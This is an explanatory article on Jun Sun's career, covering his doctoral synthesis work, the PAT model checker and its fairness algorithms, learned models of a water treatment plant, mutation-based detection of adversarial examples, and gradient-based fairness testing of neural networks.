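# The career of Jun Sun, from model checking to trustworthy AI

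## Jun Sun's training, posts and field

Jun Sun is Professor of Computer Science at Singapore Management University (SMU). He studies how to establish that software and artificial intelligence do what their makers intend. According to his SMU faculty profile, *SUN Jun*, as of May 2026 he is also co-director of the Centre for Research for Intelligent Software Engineering and a Lee Kuan Yew Fellow.

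Sun trained in formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that it meets the specification. He built PAT with Jin Song Dong and Yang Liu. PAT is a model checker, which searches a model of a system for errors. Since the late 2010s, much of his work has concerned neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. In *Research Statement*, Sun (2023) asks the same question about industrial control software, online banking, phone apps and AI: "whether these systems are built in a way which deserves our trust".

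### Degrees and doctoral work

Sun studied in Singapore on a scholarship from the country's Ministry of Education, which he held from 1998 to 2002. *Awards*, a copy of the list of honours on his website, also lists him as the top science scorer in the Chinese city of Kunshan in the 1997 college entrance examination. He received a Bachelor of Computing from the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 2002 and a PhD there in 2006. Jin Song Dong, a specialist in specification languages, supervised his doctorate. NUS Computing (2019) describes Sun as Dong's former PhD student, and Dong's NUS homepage, *Dr. DONG, Jin Song*, lists Sun among the graduates of 2006.

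Sun and Dong's published work in those years addressed a gap between how engineers describe a system and how they build it. Engineers often think in scenarios. For example, a customer inserts a card, the cash machine requests approval from the bank, the bank approves, and the machine pays out. A sequence diagram draws such a scenario with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. Every diagram covers all the participants, but a programmer has to write separate programs for the cash machine and the bank, and each program must carry out its part of every scenario. The synthesis problem is to decide whether any system satisfies all the diagrams and, if so, to construct one automatically.

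In *Synthesis of distributed processes from scenario-based specifications*, Sun and Dong (2005) started from Live Sequence Charts, a richer kind of sequence diagram that separates what may happen from what must. They translated the charts into CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation that describes a system as processes interacting through shared events. They then used CSP's algebraic laws to group together everything that each object does. These laws turn one description into another with the same behaviour, much as a(b + c) becomes ab + ac.

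Sun and Dong's method works out the behaviour of each object locally, without constructing a global state machine. The more obvious approach would be to build one machine covering every combination of the participants' states, then split it into separate programs. But the number of combinations multiplies with each new participant, so the global machine soon becomes too large to build.

Charts describe messages well but data poorly, so Sun and Dong (2006), in *Design synthesis from interaction and state-based specifications*, combined them with Z, a notation that uses set theory and logic to describe a system's data and the operations on it. In the cash machine example, the charts would fix the order of the messages and a Z specification would state how a withdrawal changes the balance. Sun and Dong generated a distributed design from the combined description, which let them handle systems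 with both heavy interaction and complicated state. The NUS School of Computing gave Sun its Dean's Research Award in 2005. He also continued to use CSP, which is named in the title of the 2008 paper that introduced PAT, *Model checking CSP revisited*.

### Posts in Singapore

After his doctorate, Sun stayed at NUS for postdoctoral work, becoming a Lee Kuan Yew Postdoctoral Fellow in 2007. That year he, Liu and Dong developed the first version of PAT. In 2010 he moved to the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), where he began as an assistant professor, according to his biography for MSR 2018, a software engineering conference. He became an associate professor and stayed until 2019. His biography on the website of FM 2026, a formal methods symposium, also lists him as a visiting scholar at MIT in 2011–2012.

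At Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), Sun still worked mainly on model checking. His staff entry in the university's *Master of Science in Security by Design* lists automated verification as his focus and describes PAT as a big part of his recent research. Two papers from the end of this period won distinguished paper awards, and both concern ordinary programs. The 2017 paper is about finding loop invariants, facts that hold on every pass through a loop and are usually needed for a proof about it. The 2018 paper is about concolic testing, in which a tool runs a program on real inputs, records the conditions that decided its path, and solves for new inputs that would send it down a different path. Sun was also a program chair of the 2014 International Symposium on Formal Methods, held in Singapore with Dong as general chair.

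Singapore Management University's *SUN Jun*, a curriculum vitae of February 2025, dates the rest of his record to the month. Sun joined SMU as Associate Professor of Information Systems in April 2019, became Associate Professor of Computer Science in April 2021, and was made a full professor in January 2022. He became deputy director of the Research Lab for Intelligent Software Engineering in April 2020 and its director in April 2022. The lab grew into a centre of nearly the same name, which he has co-directed since April 2023. He has also held the title of Lead Principal Investigator since April 2021, the year he won the grant for SMU's certified AI programme.

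Judging by the money he raised in 2019, AI was already a large part of his work when he arrived, but not yet most of it. As principal investigator he had S$749,904 for explaining AI and S$339,000 from Huawei for testing and defending AI systems, about S$1.1 million in all. Another S$1.7 million or so went to more traditional subjects: testing compilers against specifications, blocking side channels (leaks of secrets through, for example, a program's running time), and a project titled *Monitor Only if You Cannot Verify*.

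His research group, the System Analysis and Verification (SAV) Group, has kept this mixture, with projects on self-driving vehicles, neural networks, smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and the defence of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Christopher Poskitt is the other faculty member. Jingyi Wang, a former doctoral student of the group, often co-authors the neural network papers.

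Sun's teaching, like his research, has moved towards trustworthy AI. His courses at SMU have included AI Safety and Fairness in Socio-technical Systems for undergraduates, and AI System Evaluation for students on professional master's programmes. He has also taught algorithms, computational thinking, web development and software project management. His faculty profile still lists the older teaching topics, such as program analysis and formal methods.

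### Fellowships with similar names

Sun has held fellowships under three schemes, two of which carry the name of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister.

| Fellowship | University | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Kuan Yew Postdoctoral Fellowship | NUS | 2007–2010 |
| Lee Kong Chian Fellowship | SMU | 2020–2021 |
| Lee Kuan Yew Fellowship | SMU | July 2021 – June 2023 |
| Lee Kuan Yew Fellowship | SMU | July 2025 – June 2027 |

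Unlike the NUS award, which supported a researcher at the start of a career, the SMU award of almost the same name goes to existing faculty. SMU founded it in 2001 and gives it each year for research performance in the previous year, according to Singapore Management University's *Faculty Awards & Achievements*. SMU set up the Lee Kong Chian Fellowship in 2014, with money from the Lee Foundation, for faculty with an excellent research record and great promise.

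These fellowships are easy to conflate, and Sun's own group did so in a May 2021 news item that described the SMU Lee Kuan Yew Fellowship as his second, counting the NUS one as the first. The "Lee Kuan Yew Fellow" on his current profile refers to the SMU award, which runs to June 2027. Only Sun's list of honours gives the dates of the Lee Kong Chian Fellowship, so that entry is less well supported than the others.

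### Other researchers named Jun Sun

The computer science bibliography dblp's *Jun Sun* page distinguishes more than twenty people with that name and lists the SMU professor as "Jun Sun 0001". Some of the others are easy to confuse with the professor. One is at MIT, where the professor was a visitor. Another is at a research institute in Singapore, and a third is at a Zhejiang University laboratory for industrial control, a subject on which the professor has also published.

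Dong's publication list is also easy to misread, because he had an earlier doctoral student named Jing Sun, who graduated in 2003 and now works in Auckland. Many entries give only "J. Sun", and one paper from 2006 has two authors of that name.

dblp also leaves unassigned some papers that are very probably his, including a survey of causality analysis for the security of language models by Wei Zhao, Zhe Li and Jun Sun, and a paper by Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun on making data useless for training. Zhao and Zhang were doctoral students in the SMU group. SMU's curriculum vitae for Sun is the safest check for anything published up to early 2025.

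### The ideas behind the work

Someone using formal methods writes down precisely what a program should do and then tries to prove that it does so in every case. Ordinary testing shows only how the program behaves on the inputs the tester tries.

Model checking is one way to get such a proof without writing it by hand. Suppose two programs share a printer, and each is idle, waiting or printing. Together they have at most nine states, and the property to check is that they never print at the same time. The model checker starts with both programs idle, follows every step either could take, and records the states it has visited. If it reaches the state where both are printing, it reports the steps that led there as a counterexample, which the engineer can replay. If it runs out of new states first, the property holds for the model, but whether it holds for the real system depends on how accurately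 the model describes it.

Model checking is difficult for large systems because each added program multiplies the number of possible joint states. Ten programs with three states each have up to 59,049 joint states, and twenty have up to about 3.5 billion. Much of the research on model checking is about ways to avoid visiting them all. Sun and Dong avoided the same multiplication in their work on synthesis during Sun's doctoral years.

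A neural network is harder to specify. It passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple function σ such as "replace negative numbers by zero", so its output is σ(Wx + b). A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them example by example until the network's answers are mostly right. The finished network may recognise a stop sign very well, but no line in it defines a stop sign, and nobody has a complete definition to compare it with.

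Researchers therefore look for narrower properties that they can write down. They have studied robustness most, which means that a network gives the same answer when its input changes slightly. For a network f, an input x and a small distance ε, robustness requires that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. An adversarial example is an input that breaks this requirement in a harmful way. For instance, someone alters a correctly classified picture so slightly that a person may see no difference, but the network then misclassifies it.

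One adversarial example is enough to show that a network is not robust at a given input, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is robust, because there are so many variants of the input to check. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, a number with 375 digits, if each pixel may stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker. Being sure about all of them requires a proof, and someone with Sun's training can contribute to that work.

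The word "fairness" has two unrelated meanings in Sun's papers. In the work on model checking, it is the assumption that a scheduler will not forever ignore a process or event that keeps being able to act. In the earlier example of the two programs and the printer, a model checker testing whether the second program will ever request the printer can always find a counterexample, an endless run in which the scheduler picks the first program every time. If no real scheduler behaves like that, the counterexample is useless, and a fairness assumption makes the checker disregard it. *PAT: Towards flexible verification under fairness* (2009) uses the word in this sense.

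In the work on AI, fairness concerns discrimination, not schedulers. Individual fairness requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, get the same decision. If a bank's network approves a loan application, it should still approve it when only the applicant's sex is changed. Robustness is defined in the same way, except that the change is a small one to the pixels, so a method for finding adversarial examples can be adapted to look for discrimination. Sun and his co-authors did this in the journal paper *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers Through Adversarial Sampling*.

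## The PAT model checker, built with Yang Liu and Jin Song Dong

PAT, the Process Analysis Toolkit, lets users model a system, step through its behaviour and check its properties. Sun, Liu and Dong started it at NUS in 2007. Liu, Sun and Dong explained in *An Analyzer for Extended Compositional Process Algebras* (2008) that PAT grew out of research on scheduling fairness. Many systems work only if the scheduler is fair, and existing model checkers offered little support for checking systems under that assumption.

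Accounts of who led the project differ. A course notice that NUS published around 2010 names Sun as the founder of PAT, while NUS's *Citation for Professor Dong Jin Song* (2020) credits Dong with leading the team. Liu's page on the NUS website hosted the 2008 version, and his doctoral research contributed to the tool. Sun is first author of the main papers on the language and the fairness algorithm, and Liu is first author of those on the software as a whole. This may reflect how they divided the work, but author order is weak evidence.

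Liu finished his PhD in 2010 and became an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, in 2012. Dong stayed at NUS, and later co-founded the company Dependable Intelligence and developed a machine learning system called Silas. The three kept working on PAT together after Sun left for SUTD in 2010. In a 2012 talk, Liu said the team had about 30 people and the program had a million lines of code.

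### The input language

PAT's language extends CSP, the notation by Tony Hoare that Sun had used in his doctoral work. An early manual, *PAT: Language Syntax and Semantics* by Sun, Liu and Dong, gives a drinks machine as an example:

```
VM() = insertcoin -> coffee -> VM();
```

The machine takes a coin, serves a coffee and starts again. Users build larger systems by combining processes. Processes combined with the parallel operator (‖) perform their shared events together, so a customer can insert a coin only when the machine is ready for one. Processes combined with the interleaving operator (|||) take their steps independently.

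In plain CSP, users have to model a shared variable as one more process, which is cumbersome. Sun and his co-authors added variables, arrays and message queues, and let users attach a short program to an event. The manual illustrates this with a puzzle in which four people must cross a bridge at night with one torch. A single event moves the knight and the lady to the north side and adds two minutes to the time. PAT carries out the event and its program as one indivisible step. Processes cannot share an event that has a program attached, because two programs might then change the same variable at once. Later papers call the extended language CSP#.

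### How PAT checks a property

Suppose one process saves a file over and over while another scans for viruses over and over, and the user asks whether a save ever happens. In PAT's notation the question looks roughly like this:

```
Saver()   = save -> Saver();
Scanner() = scan -> Scanner();
System()  = Saver() ||| Scanner();
#assert System() |= <> save;
```

The last line states the property in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes endless runs of a system. Its main operators are ◇ ("eventually"), typed as `<>`, and □ ("always"), typed as `[]`.

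PAT interprets the model as a graph. Each state records what the processes can do next, the values of the variables and the contents of the queues. Each arrow between states is an event. In this example, both processes are back where they started after every event, so the graph has a single state with two arrows leading back to it, one for `save` and one for `scan`.

PAT then negates the property and converts the result into a Büchi automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the endless runs in which the property fails. In this example, those are the runs that contain no save. PAT combines the automaton with the graph and keeps only the steps that both allow.

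An endless run through a finite graph must eventually repeat states, so a violation always involves a loop. PAT looks for loops with Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm for strongly connected components, which are groups of states with a path from each state to every other. PAT builds the graph as it searches, so it can stop at the first violation.

In the example, only the `scan` arrow remains, and it forms a loop. Without a fairness assumption, PAT reports the run "scan, scan, scan…" as a counterexample. Under weak fairness, it also checks that every event available throughout the loop occurs somewhere in it. Both `save` and `scan` are available throughout, but only `scan` occurs, so PAT discards the loop. It finds no other loop and reports that the property holds.

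Users can apply fairness to events or to whole processes. If a single process could either save or scan at each step, fairness between events would still remove the counterexample, but fairness between processes would not, because that process keeps acting by scanning.

### Weak, strong and strong global fairness

Under weak fairness, an event that is always available from some point on must occur infinitely often. In LTL, this is ◇□(available) ⇒ □◇(occurs).

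Strong fairness requires that an event occur infinitely often if it becomes available infinitely often, even if it is not continuously available: □◇(available) ⇒ □◇(occurs). Suppose the virus scanner locks the file during each scan, so saving is possible only between scans. Endless scanning now satisfies weak fairness, because saving is not available throughout the loop, but it violates strong fairness, because saving becomes available in every round.

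Under strong global fairness, which Fischer and Jiang proposed in 2006, a system that visits a state infinitely often must take every possible step from that state infinitely often. For example, if an event `toss` can lead to heads or tails, strong fairness allows an endless run of heads, since `toss` keeps occurring, but strong global fairness requires both results to keep coming up.

PAT handles all three with one search, as Si, Sun and colleagues (2014) set out in *Model checking with fairness assumptions using PAT*. Only the test on each component changes:

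- For weak fairness, PAT discards the whole component if some event is available in all its states but never occurs in it. Every smaller loop inside would have the same fault.
- For strong fairness, PAT deletes only the states where such a neglected event is available, then searches the rest, since a loop that avoids those states may still be fair.
- For strong global fairness, PAT discards the component if the system has any step leading out of it.

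The running time is proportional to the number of steps in the combined graph, except under strong fairness, where in the worst case it is proportional to the number of steps times the number of states.

Sun and his colleagues compared PAT with SPIN, an established model checker that supported only weak fairness between processes. SPIN's users could write other fairness assumptions into the property being checked, in the form "if the run is fair, then…". But the automaton SPIN builds from such a formula can grow exponentially with the formula's length, and for strong fairness this approach was impractical even in a network of three devices.

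A stronger fairness assumption rules out more counterexamples, some of which may be real. A proof under strong global fairness does not apply if the actual scheduler is only weakly fair.

### Tests on network protocols

In *PAT: Towards Flexible Verification under Fairness* (2009), Sun, Liu and colleagues tested the tool mainly on population protocols. These are rules for networks of small devices, such as wireless sensors, that interact in pairs and update their states. In leader election, for example, the devices must settle on exactly one leader whatever states they start in, a requirement written in LTL as ◇□(one leader). The table shows a selection from a fuller set of results published by Si and colleagues, with times in seconds.

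| System | Size | Fairness | Property holds? | PAT | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election, complete network | 8 | Weak | Yes | 726.6 | 5,720 |
| Leader election, tree | 13 | Weak | Yes | 548.6 | 3,200 |
| Peterson's mutual exclusion algorithm | 4 | Weak | Yes | 1.7 | over 671 |
| Leader election, ring | 8 | Weak | No | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| Leader election, ring | 5 | Strong global | Yes | 299.0 | not supported |
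| Token circulation, ring | 9 | Strong global | Yes | 640.2 | not supported |
| Dining philosophers | 15 | None | No | 56.1 | under 0.1 |

PAT was several times faster than SPIN at proving properties under weak fairness, but SPIN often found counterexamples sooner. Si and colleagues attribute this partly to each tool's search order and partly to PAT's method, which has to complete a component before testing it.

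The comparison on the network protocols also put SPIN at a disadvantage. To match PAT's fairness between events, the researchers turned each event into a separate process, and SPIN's running time rises with the number of processes. The 2014 paper doesn't appear to report a new test either, since it lists a different processor from the 2009 paper but gives identical times for the systems that appear in both.

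PAT's ability to handle larger networks exposed a failure in a token circulation protocol, which should keep exactly one token travelling round a ring. Under weak fairness, the protocol works with three devices, but PAT found a counterexample with five, since the sequence of messages that breaks the protocol needs at least four. Under strong global fairness, the protocol passed every check up to nine devices.

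Both papers mention previously unknown bugs. *Verification of Population Ring Protocols in PAT* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2009) describes one in detail, in a leader election protocol from Jiang's 2007 Yale doctoral thesis. The protocol is for rings with an odd number of devices. Leaders fire "bullets" that remove other leaders they hit. A "barrier" moves round the ring, absorbs bullets and sends out "probes", which create a leader if they meet none on the way round.

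PAT found that a ring of three devices could get stuck with two leaders. One leader keeps firing at the other, and the barrier absorbs each bullet before it takes effect. The barrier cannot move until its probe does, and a leader is blocking the probe. Every possible step from these states leads back into the same loop, so even strong global fairness does not exclude it.

Jiang confirmed the counterexample, which simulations had missed. The rule that leaders absorb probes was in the text of the thesis but missing from the pseudocode. The idea behind the protocol was therefore not at fault, but anyone who programmed from the pseudocode would have reproduced the error. Liu and colleagues found no counterexample in a corrected version with three devices, but the check for five ran out of memory.

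Liu's 2012 talk lists another bug, in Trickle, an algorithm that spreads code updates through a sensor network while limiting traffic.

### PAT 3 and checkers for new domains

Writing a model checker from scratch takes years because it needs a language parser, a simulator, search algorithms and a way to display counterexamples. By 2010 the team had reorganised PAT so that several languages could share most of these parts. *Developing Model Checkers Using PAT*, by Liu, Sun and Dong (2010), describes four plug-in modules, for concurrent systems, real-time systems, web services and systems with random behaviour.

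The team redesigned the program again for version 3, described in *PAT 3* (Liu, Sun and Dong, 2011). The new design has four layers. At the top, a module for each domain reads that domain's language and defines how its models behave. An abstraction layer can reduce a system with infinitely many states to a finite one. Below it, an intermediate layer puts every model into one of three common forms: an ordinary state graph, one with time, or one with probabilities. The bottom layer contains the search algorithms.

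The intermediate layer makes the algorithms reusable. For searches that visit states one by one, each module supplies two functions. `MoveOneStep` takes a state and returns the possible next steps, and the other function gives each state a unique identifier. The same search can then run on a security protocol or a sensor network. Someone adding a language has to write its parser and its rules of behaviour, but not a new search.

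To test PAT's design, the team built a module for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The work took less than a month and required seven classes (units of program code), some of which PAT generated. The team already understood the design, so an outsider might need longer. Uppaal, a specialised timed-automata tool in development since 1995, ran faster than the new module.

Other comparisons gave mixed results. On a railway control system with eight processes, PAT took 349 seconds and Uppaal took 20.7. On a randomised algorithm that lets six processes reach agreement, PAT took 5.9 seconds and PRISM, a checker for probabilistic systems, took 1,755. PRISM was far quicker on a probabilistic version of the dining philosophers. Liu and colleagues caution that such comparisons may not be entirely fair because the tools use different languages and methods.

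### The growing number of states

Like other model checkers, PAT is limited mainly by the number of states, which grows with the size of the system. In Liu and colleagues' tests on rings of devices, token circulation had 244 states with three devices and 388,076 with eight. A protocol that gives each device's two neighbours different colours had 122,856 states with three devices, and PAT ran out of memory with four.

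PAT has several ways to reduce the number of states it visits. Process counter abstraction treats identical processes as interchangeable and records only how many are in each state. Ten identical processes with three states each have 59,049 joint states but only 66 different counts. The method suits properties that do not depend on which process is which. Symmetry reduction similarly treats states as equivalent if they differ only in which identical part plays which role.

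With partial order reduction, PAT need not explore both orders when two processes take steps that do not affect each other. For real-time systems, zone abstraction groups clock readings that allow the same behaviour. PAT can also represent many states as a logical formula instead of listing them individually.

How much this helps depends on the model. In the 2010 tests, PAT handled 200 processes in a standard problem about readers and writers sharing data in 77.5 seconds, while FDR, an established checker for CSP, took 81.2 seconds to handle 16. But with ten dining philosophers, PAT took 430 seconds and FDR took 0.11, because FDR has a compression technique that suits that model.

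Fairness assumptions can also limit partial order reduction, which postpones or skips events that are irrelevant to the property being checked. It cannot do this to events named in a fairness assumption, so Sun and colleagues let users attach fairness to individual events, leaving the others open to reduction.

### Users, award and maintenance

PAT had more than 1,100 registered users in 2011, according to the tutorial announcement *Build Your Own Model Checker in One Month*. By Liu's count, it had more than 1,900 users from over 400 organisations by 2012. An undated page by Sun's group at SMU, *Software Toolkits*, gives 3,502 users from 932 organisations in 87 countries and regions. The NUS citation for Dong mentions "over 150 countries", and neither source explains the difference.

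Registration does not show whether people ran the program more than once or used it on a real system. Liu's list of organisations includes Microsoft and Sony, but a single employee could have put either company on it by registering. Published research is better evidence of use. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists 56 publications that cite PAT, though some may mention it without using it.

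In November 2018 Sun, Liu and Dong won the 20 Year ICFEM Most Influential System Award for PAT at the International Conference on Formal Engineering Methods in Gold Coast, Australia. According to NUS Computing, it was one of four awards the conference gave for influential work that universities and industry widely cite and use.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains PAT. Version 3.5.1 dates from August 2013, and the SMU group's page sends readers to the NUS website for the latest version.

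## From industrial control systems to neural networks

PAT checks models that people write by hand. At SUTD, Sun also began to study systems that nobody could describe well enough to model by hand, first a water treatment plant and then neural networks. He and his co-authors either learned a model from recorded data or made small changes to a system and observed how its behaviour changed.

### A water plant that experts could not model

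SUTD built Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working purification plant, for security research. It can produce five gallons of drinking water a minute through six stages, including filtration and reverse osmosis. Each stage has a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors such as level gauges and operates valves and pumps. The controllers' programs are simple, but the water flow and chemical reactions are complex. Wang, Sun and colleagues report in *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017) that experts from Singapore's public utilities board spent months trying to model the plant and failed.

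The plant may shut itself down when a sensor leaves its safe range, and restarting it is expensive. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether the share of time each sensor spent out of range would stay below a threshold in the long run. They could not restart the plant hundreds of times to find out, so they learned a model from four days of a seven-day log of normal operation and tested it on the other three.

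Sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so the method first converts them into answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the water in the first tank is above 1,100 mm. This turns the log into a string of 0s and 1s. The method learns a Markov chain from this string, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Each state is the last few symbols of the string, and the method adds more symbols only while doing so noticeably changes the prediction. In one example, the chain has three states and spends 40% of its time in state 1, 31% in state 00 and 29% in state 10. If 1 means "out of range", the long-run probability of a violation is 0.4.

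If the probability is below the threshold, the method reports the property as verified, with the chain as evidence. Otherwise it counts the violations in the test log. If these also exceed the threshold, it reports a violation. If they do not, the chain is too coarse, so the method adds another yes-or-no question and learns a new chain.

Wang and colleagues evaluated 47 properties of 24 sensors. The training log contained no violations of 19 of them, so the method had nothing to learn from for those. Of the other 28, the method verified 24 and reported four as violated.

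The title rightly puts "verifying" in quotation marks. The threshold was 20% above the rate in the training log, so a chain that merely reproduced the log would pass. The method uses the test log only when the chain fails, so it passed a property of a conductivity sensor that was out of range 60% of the time in the training log and all of the time in the test log. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model learned from limited data carries no guarantee.

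### Learning normal behaviour from altered code

A log of normal operation does not show where normal behaviour ends. In *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation*, Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2016) proposed generating examples of abnormal behaviour by making small changes, or mutations, to the control programs and recording what the plant then did. They reasoned that an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would also make small changes.

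In *Learning from Mutants*, Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018) automated the idea on a simulator of SWaT. They generated 700 altered versions, each with one random change to one controller's program, such as replacing > with ≥ or + with −. Only 91 had any physical effect. They ran the original and the altered versions for 30 simulated minutes from each of 20 starting points, logging the levels of five tanks every 5 milliseconds.

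Each training example pairs the tank levels at one moment with the levels 250 milliseconds later. An altered program can behave normally for a long time before the changed line has any effect, so the researchers also ran the original program from the same levels. They labelled a pair abnormal only if the two outcomes differed.

They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups. It classified 63% of unseen pairs correctly with a straight boundary and 91% with a curved one. The curved-boundary version recognised 99.3% of normal pairs and 82.8% of abnormal ones. A statistical test on further normal runs from five new starting points supported treating this classifier as an invariant, a condition that normal operation satisfies.

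Chen and colleagues tried 55 attacks, and the classifier detected 47 of them, or 85%:

- It detected all 15 network attacks, which falsified sensor readings or commands to valves and pumps. It caught two of these late, because the false reading drifted by only 1 mm per second and at first had no physical effect.
- It detected 32 of 40 random changes to the control code. The other eight produced behaviour too close to normal.

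These results come from a simulator that models water flow but not chemistry, and random code changes may be easier to detect than a skilled attacker's. For attacks on the level gauges, Chen and colleagues assumed that the log still received the true levels, so an attacker who could also falsify the log might escape detection. With an error rate of 0.7% on normal pairs, a monitor that checked a new pair every 5 milliseconds would wrongly flag more than one a second, so it would have to wait for many flags before raising an alarm.

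### Detecting adversarial examples by altering the network

In 2018 Sun and his co-authors applied mutation to neural networks. Retraining a network on known adversarial examples does little against new kinds of attack, and proofs of robustness were slow and worked only for some networks. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) instead looked for a way to recognise an adversarial example when the network receives it. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in 2019.

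Wang and colleagues took their mutations from DeepMutation, another group's method for judging the quality of test sets, and they do not cite *Learning from Mutants*, so seeing their work as the water plant method carried over to AI is an interpretation. However, Sun worked on both projects, Chen and colleagues thank Wang for help with the statistics, and both projects use the same sequential test.

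The method relies on attackers usually trying to change an image as little as possible, which leaves the altered image just across the boundary between two answers, say "cat" and "dog". A small change to the network moves this boundary slightly, often enough to return an adversarial image to its original label. A normal image is usually far enough from the boundary to keep its label.

Wang and colleagues measure this with the label change rate. For a network f, an input x and a set F of mutated networks, it is

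ς(x) = |{fᵢ ∈ F : fᵢ(x) ≠ f(x)}| / |F|

or the share of mutants that disagree with the original network about x. The set includes only mutants that keep at least 90% of the original's accuracy.

They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used adversarial examples from five published attacks, along with images that the network got wrong without any attack. With one type of mutation on MNIST, the label changed on an average of 3.9% of mutants for normal digits and 28% to 59% for adversarial examples, depending on the attack.

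#### The sequential test

Running every image through hundreds of mutants would be wasteful, so the detector stops as soon as it has enough evidence. It compares two possibilities: that the image's true label change rate is p₁, slightly below a threshold, or p₀, slightly above it. After n mutants, z of which changed the label, it computes

ratio = p₁ᶻ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ / p₀ᶻ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ

With the error bounds set at 5%, the detector flags the image as adversarial when the ratio falls to 0.053 and accepts it as normal when the ratio reaches 19. Between those values, it tries another mutant.

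For the MNIST figures above, the paper's settings give a threshold of 4.41%, with p₁ = 3.97% and p₀ = 4.85%. Each label change multiplies the ratio by about 0.82, and each unchanged label by about 1.009. If 16 of the first 32 mutants change the label, the ratio is about 0.047 and the detector raises an alarm. If no mutant changes the label, the detector needs about 320 mutants to accept the image.

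#### Detection rates and false alarms

The table shows the results at the most sensitive setting.

| Mutation | MNIST: adversarial detected | MNIST: normal accepted | CIFAR10: adversarial detected | CIFAR10: normal accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of some neurons' weights | 96.4% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Replace some weights with random values | 94.9% | 90.8% | 85.5% | 79.3% |
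| Shuffle the weights within some neurons | 91.4% | 92.9% | 74.8% | 81.6% |
| Swap neurons within a layer | 83.9% | 94.7% | 56.6% | 84.6% |

Reversing signs detected the most adversarial examples, using an average of 74 mutants on MNIST and 86 on CIFAR10. A check took less than a tenth of a second when the mutants were prepared in advance.

But the same mutation also flagged 26% of normal CIFAR10 images. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, only about 3% of the alarms would be real. The 5% error bound does not prevent these false alarms because it only limits mistakes about whether an image's label change rate is above the threshold, and some normal images really are above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

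The researchers also did not test the detector against attackers who know about it. Such an attacker could push an image further past the boundary, but the change would be more visible. The networks were small, with 236 neurons for MNIST and 7,914 for CIFAR10 by the researchers' count.

An earlier version, *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), by Wang, Sun, Zhang and Wang, altered the input instead of the network. The 2019 method did better than this version and another older detector in over half of the comparisons. Sun and Wang later tried a third approach, which uses adversarial attacks to detect abnormal inputs. Sun also wrote a 2021 paper with Yifan Jia, Poskitt, Chen and others on adversarial attacks against the learned anomaly detectors of cyber-physical systems.

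### Searching for discriminatory pairs

*White-box Fairness Testing through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2020) adapted adversarial attack techniques to look for discrimination. It won an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award at ICSE 2020. Peixin Zhang was at Zhejiang University, and the co-authors included Sun, Jin Song Dong and Huawei's Ting Dai.

The method, Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), looks for violations of individual fairness. Two records x and x′ form a discriminatory pair for a network D if they differ in at least one protected attribute, match on every unprotected attribute, and D(x) ≠ D(x′). This definition does not cover discrimination through proxies, such as a postcode that reveals race.

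It is easy to check one record by changing its protected attributes in every possible way and seeing whether the answer changes. Finding records where it does is harder. Earlier tools searched largely at random or used slower logical methods. ADF uses the gradient, which shows how strongly and in which direction the output responds to a small change in each input. "White-box" means that the tester can see inside the network to compute the gradient.

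Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, the journal version, explain the search in two phases:

1. **Global search.** ADF starts from a real record x and picks the x′ for which the network's output differs most. It computes the gradient for both records and finds the unprotected attributes where the two gradients have the same sign. It moves these attributes one step in that direction in both records, then checks whether the network now treats them differently. If not, it repeats the process.
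2. **Local search.** Around each pair it has found, ADF looks for more by changing attributes that barely affect the output. It chooses an attribute a with probability proportional to 1/(|gₐ| + |g′ₐ|), where gₐ and g′ₐ are the gradients for the two records, and moves it one step up or down at random.

An ordinary adversarial attack might push both records across the decision boundary, leaving them with the same answer. ADF is designed to push only one across. Its rule about matching signs is approximate, because two gradients can have the same sign but very different sizes.

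In one example, the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using Census Income, a dataset with 32,561 training records. For one man in the data, changing his sex did not change the prediction. After ADF raised his weekly hours from 40 to 41, changed three other attributes by one step, and changed his country code, the prediction did depend on sex. In the local phase, ADF found another discriminatory pair by putting the hours back to 40.

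One weakness of ADF is that it treats country codes as quantities, so the new record may not resemble any real person. The original code, 100, meant that the country was missing. ADF lowered it to 99, then replaced it with 39, the highest valid code.

Zhang and colleagues reported that the 2020 version of ADF explored about 9 times as much of the search space as earlier methods and found about 25 times as many discriminatory cases, in one-seventh to one-half of the time. According to the journal version, the 25-fold gain is over AEQUITAS, which searches at random around cases it has already found. ADF's success rate was 324% higher in the global phase and 32% higher in the local phase than that of Symbolic Generation, which approximates the network with a decision tree and solves for new inputs. Retraining networks on the cases ADF found reduced discrimination by an average of 57% on three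 tabular datasets.

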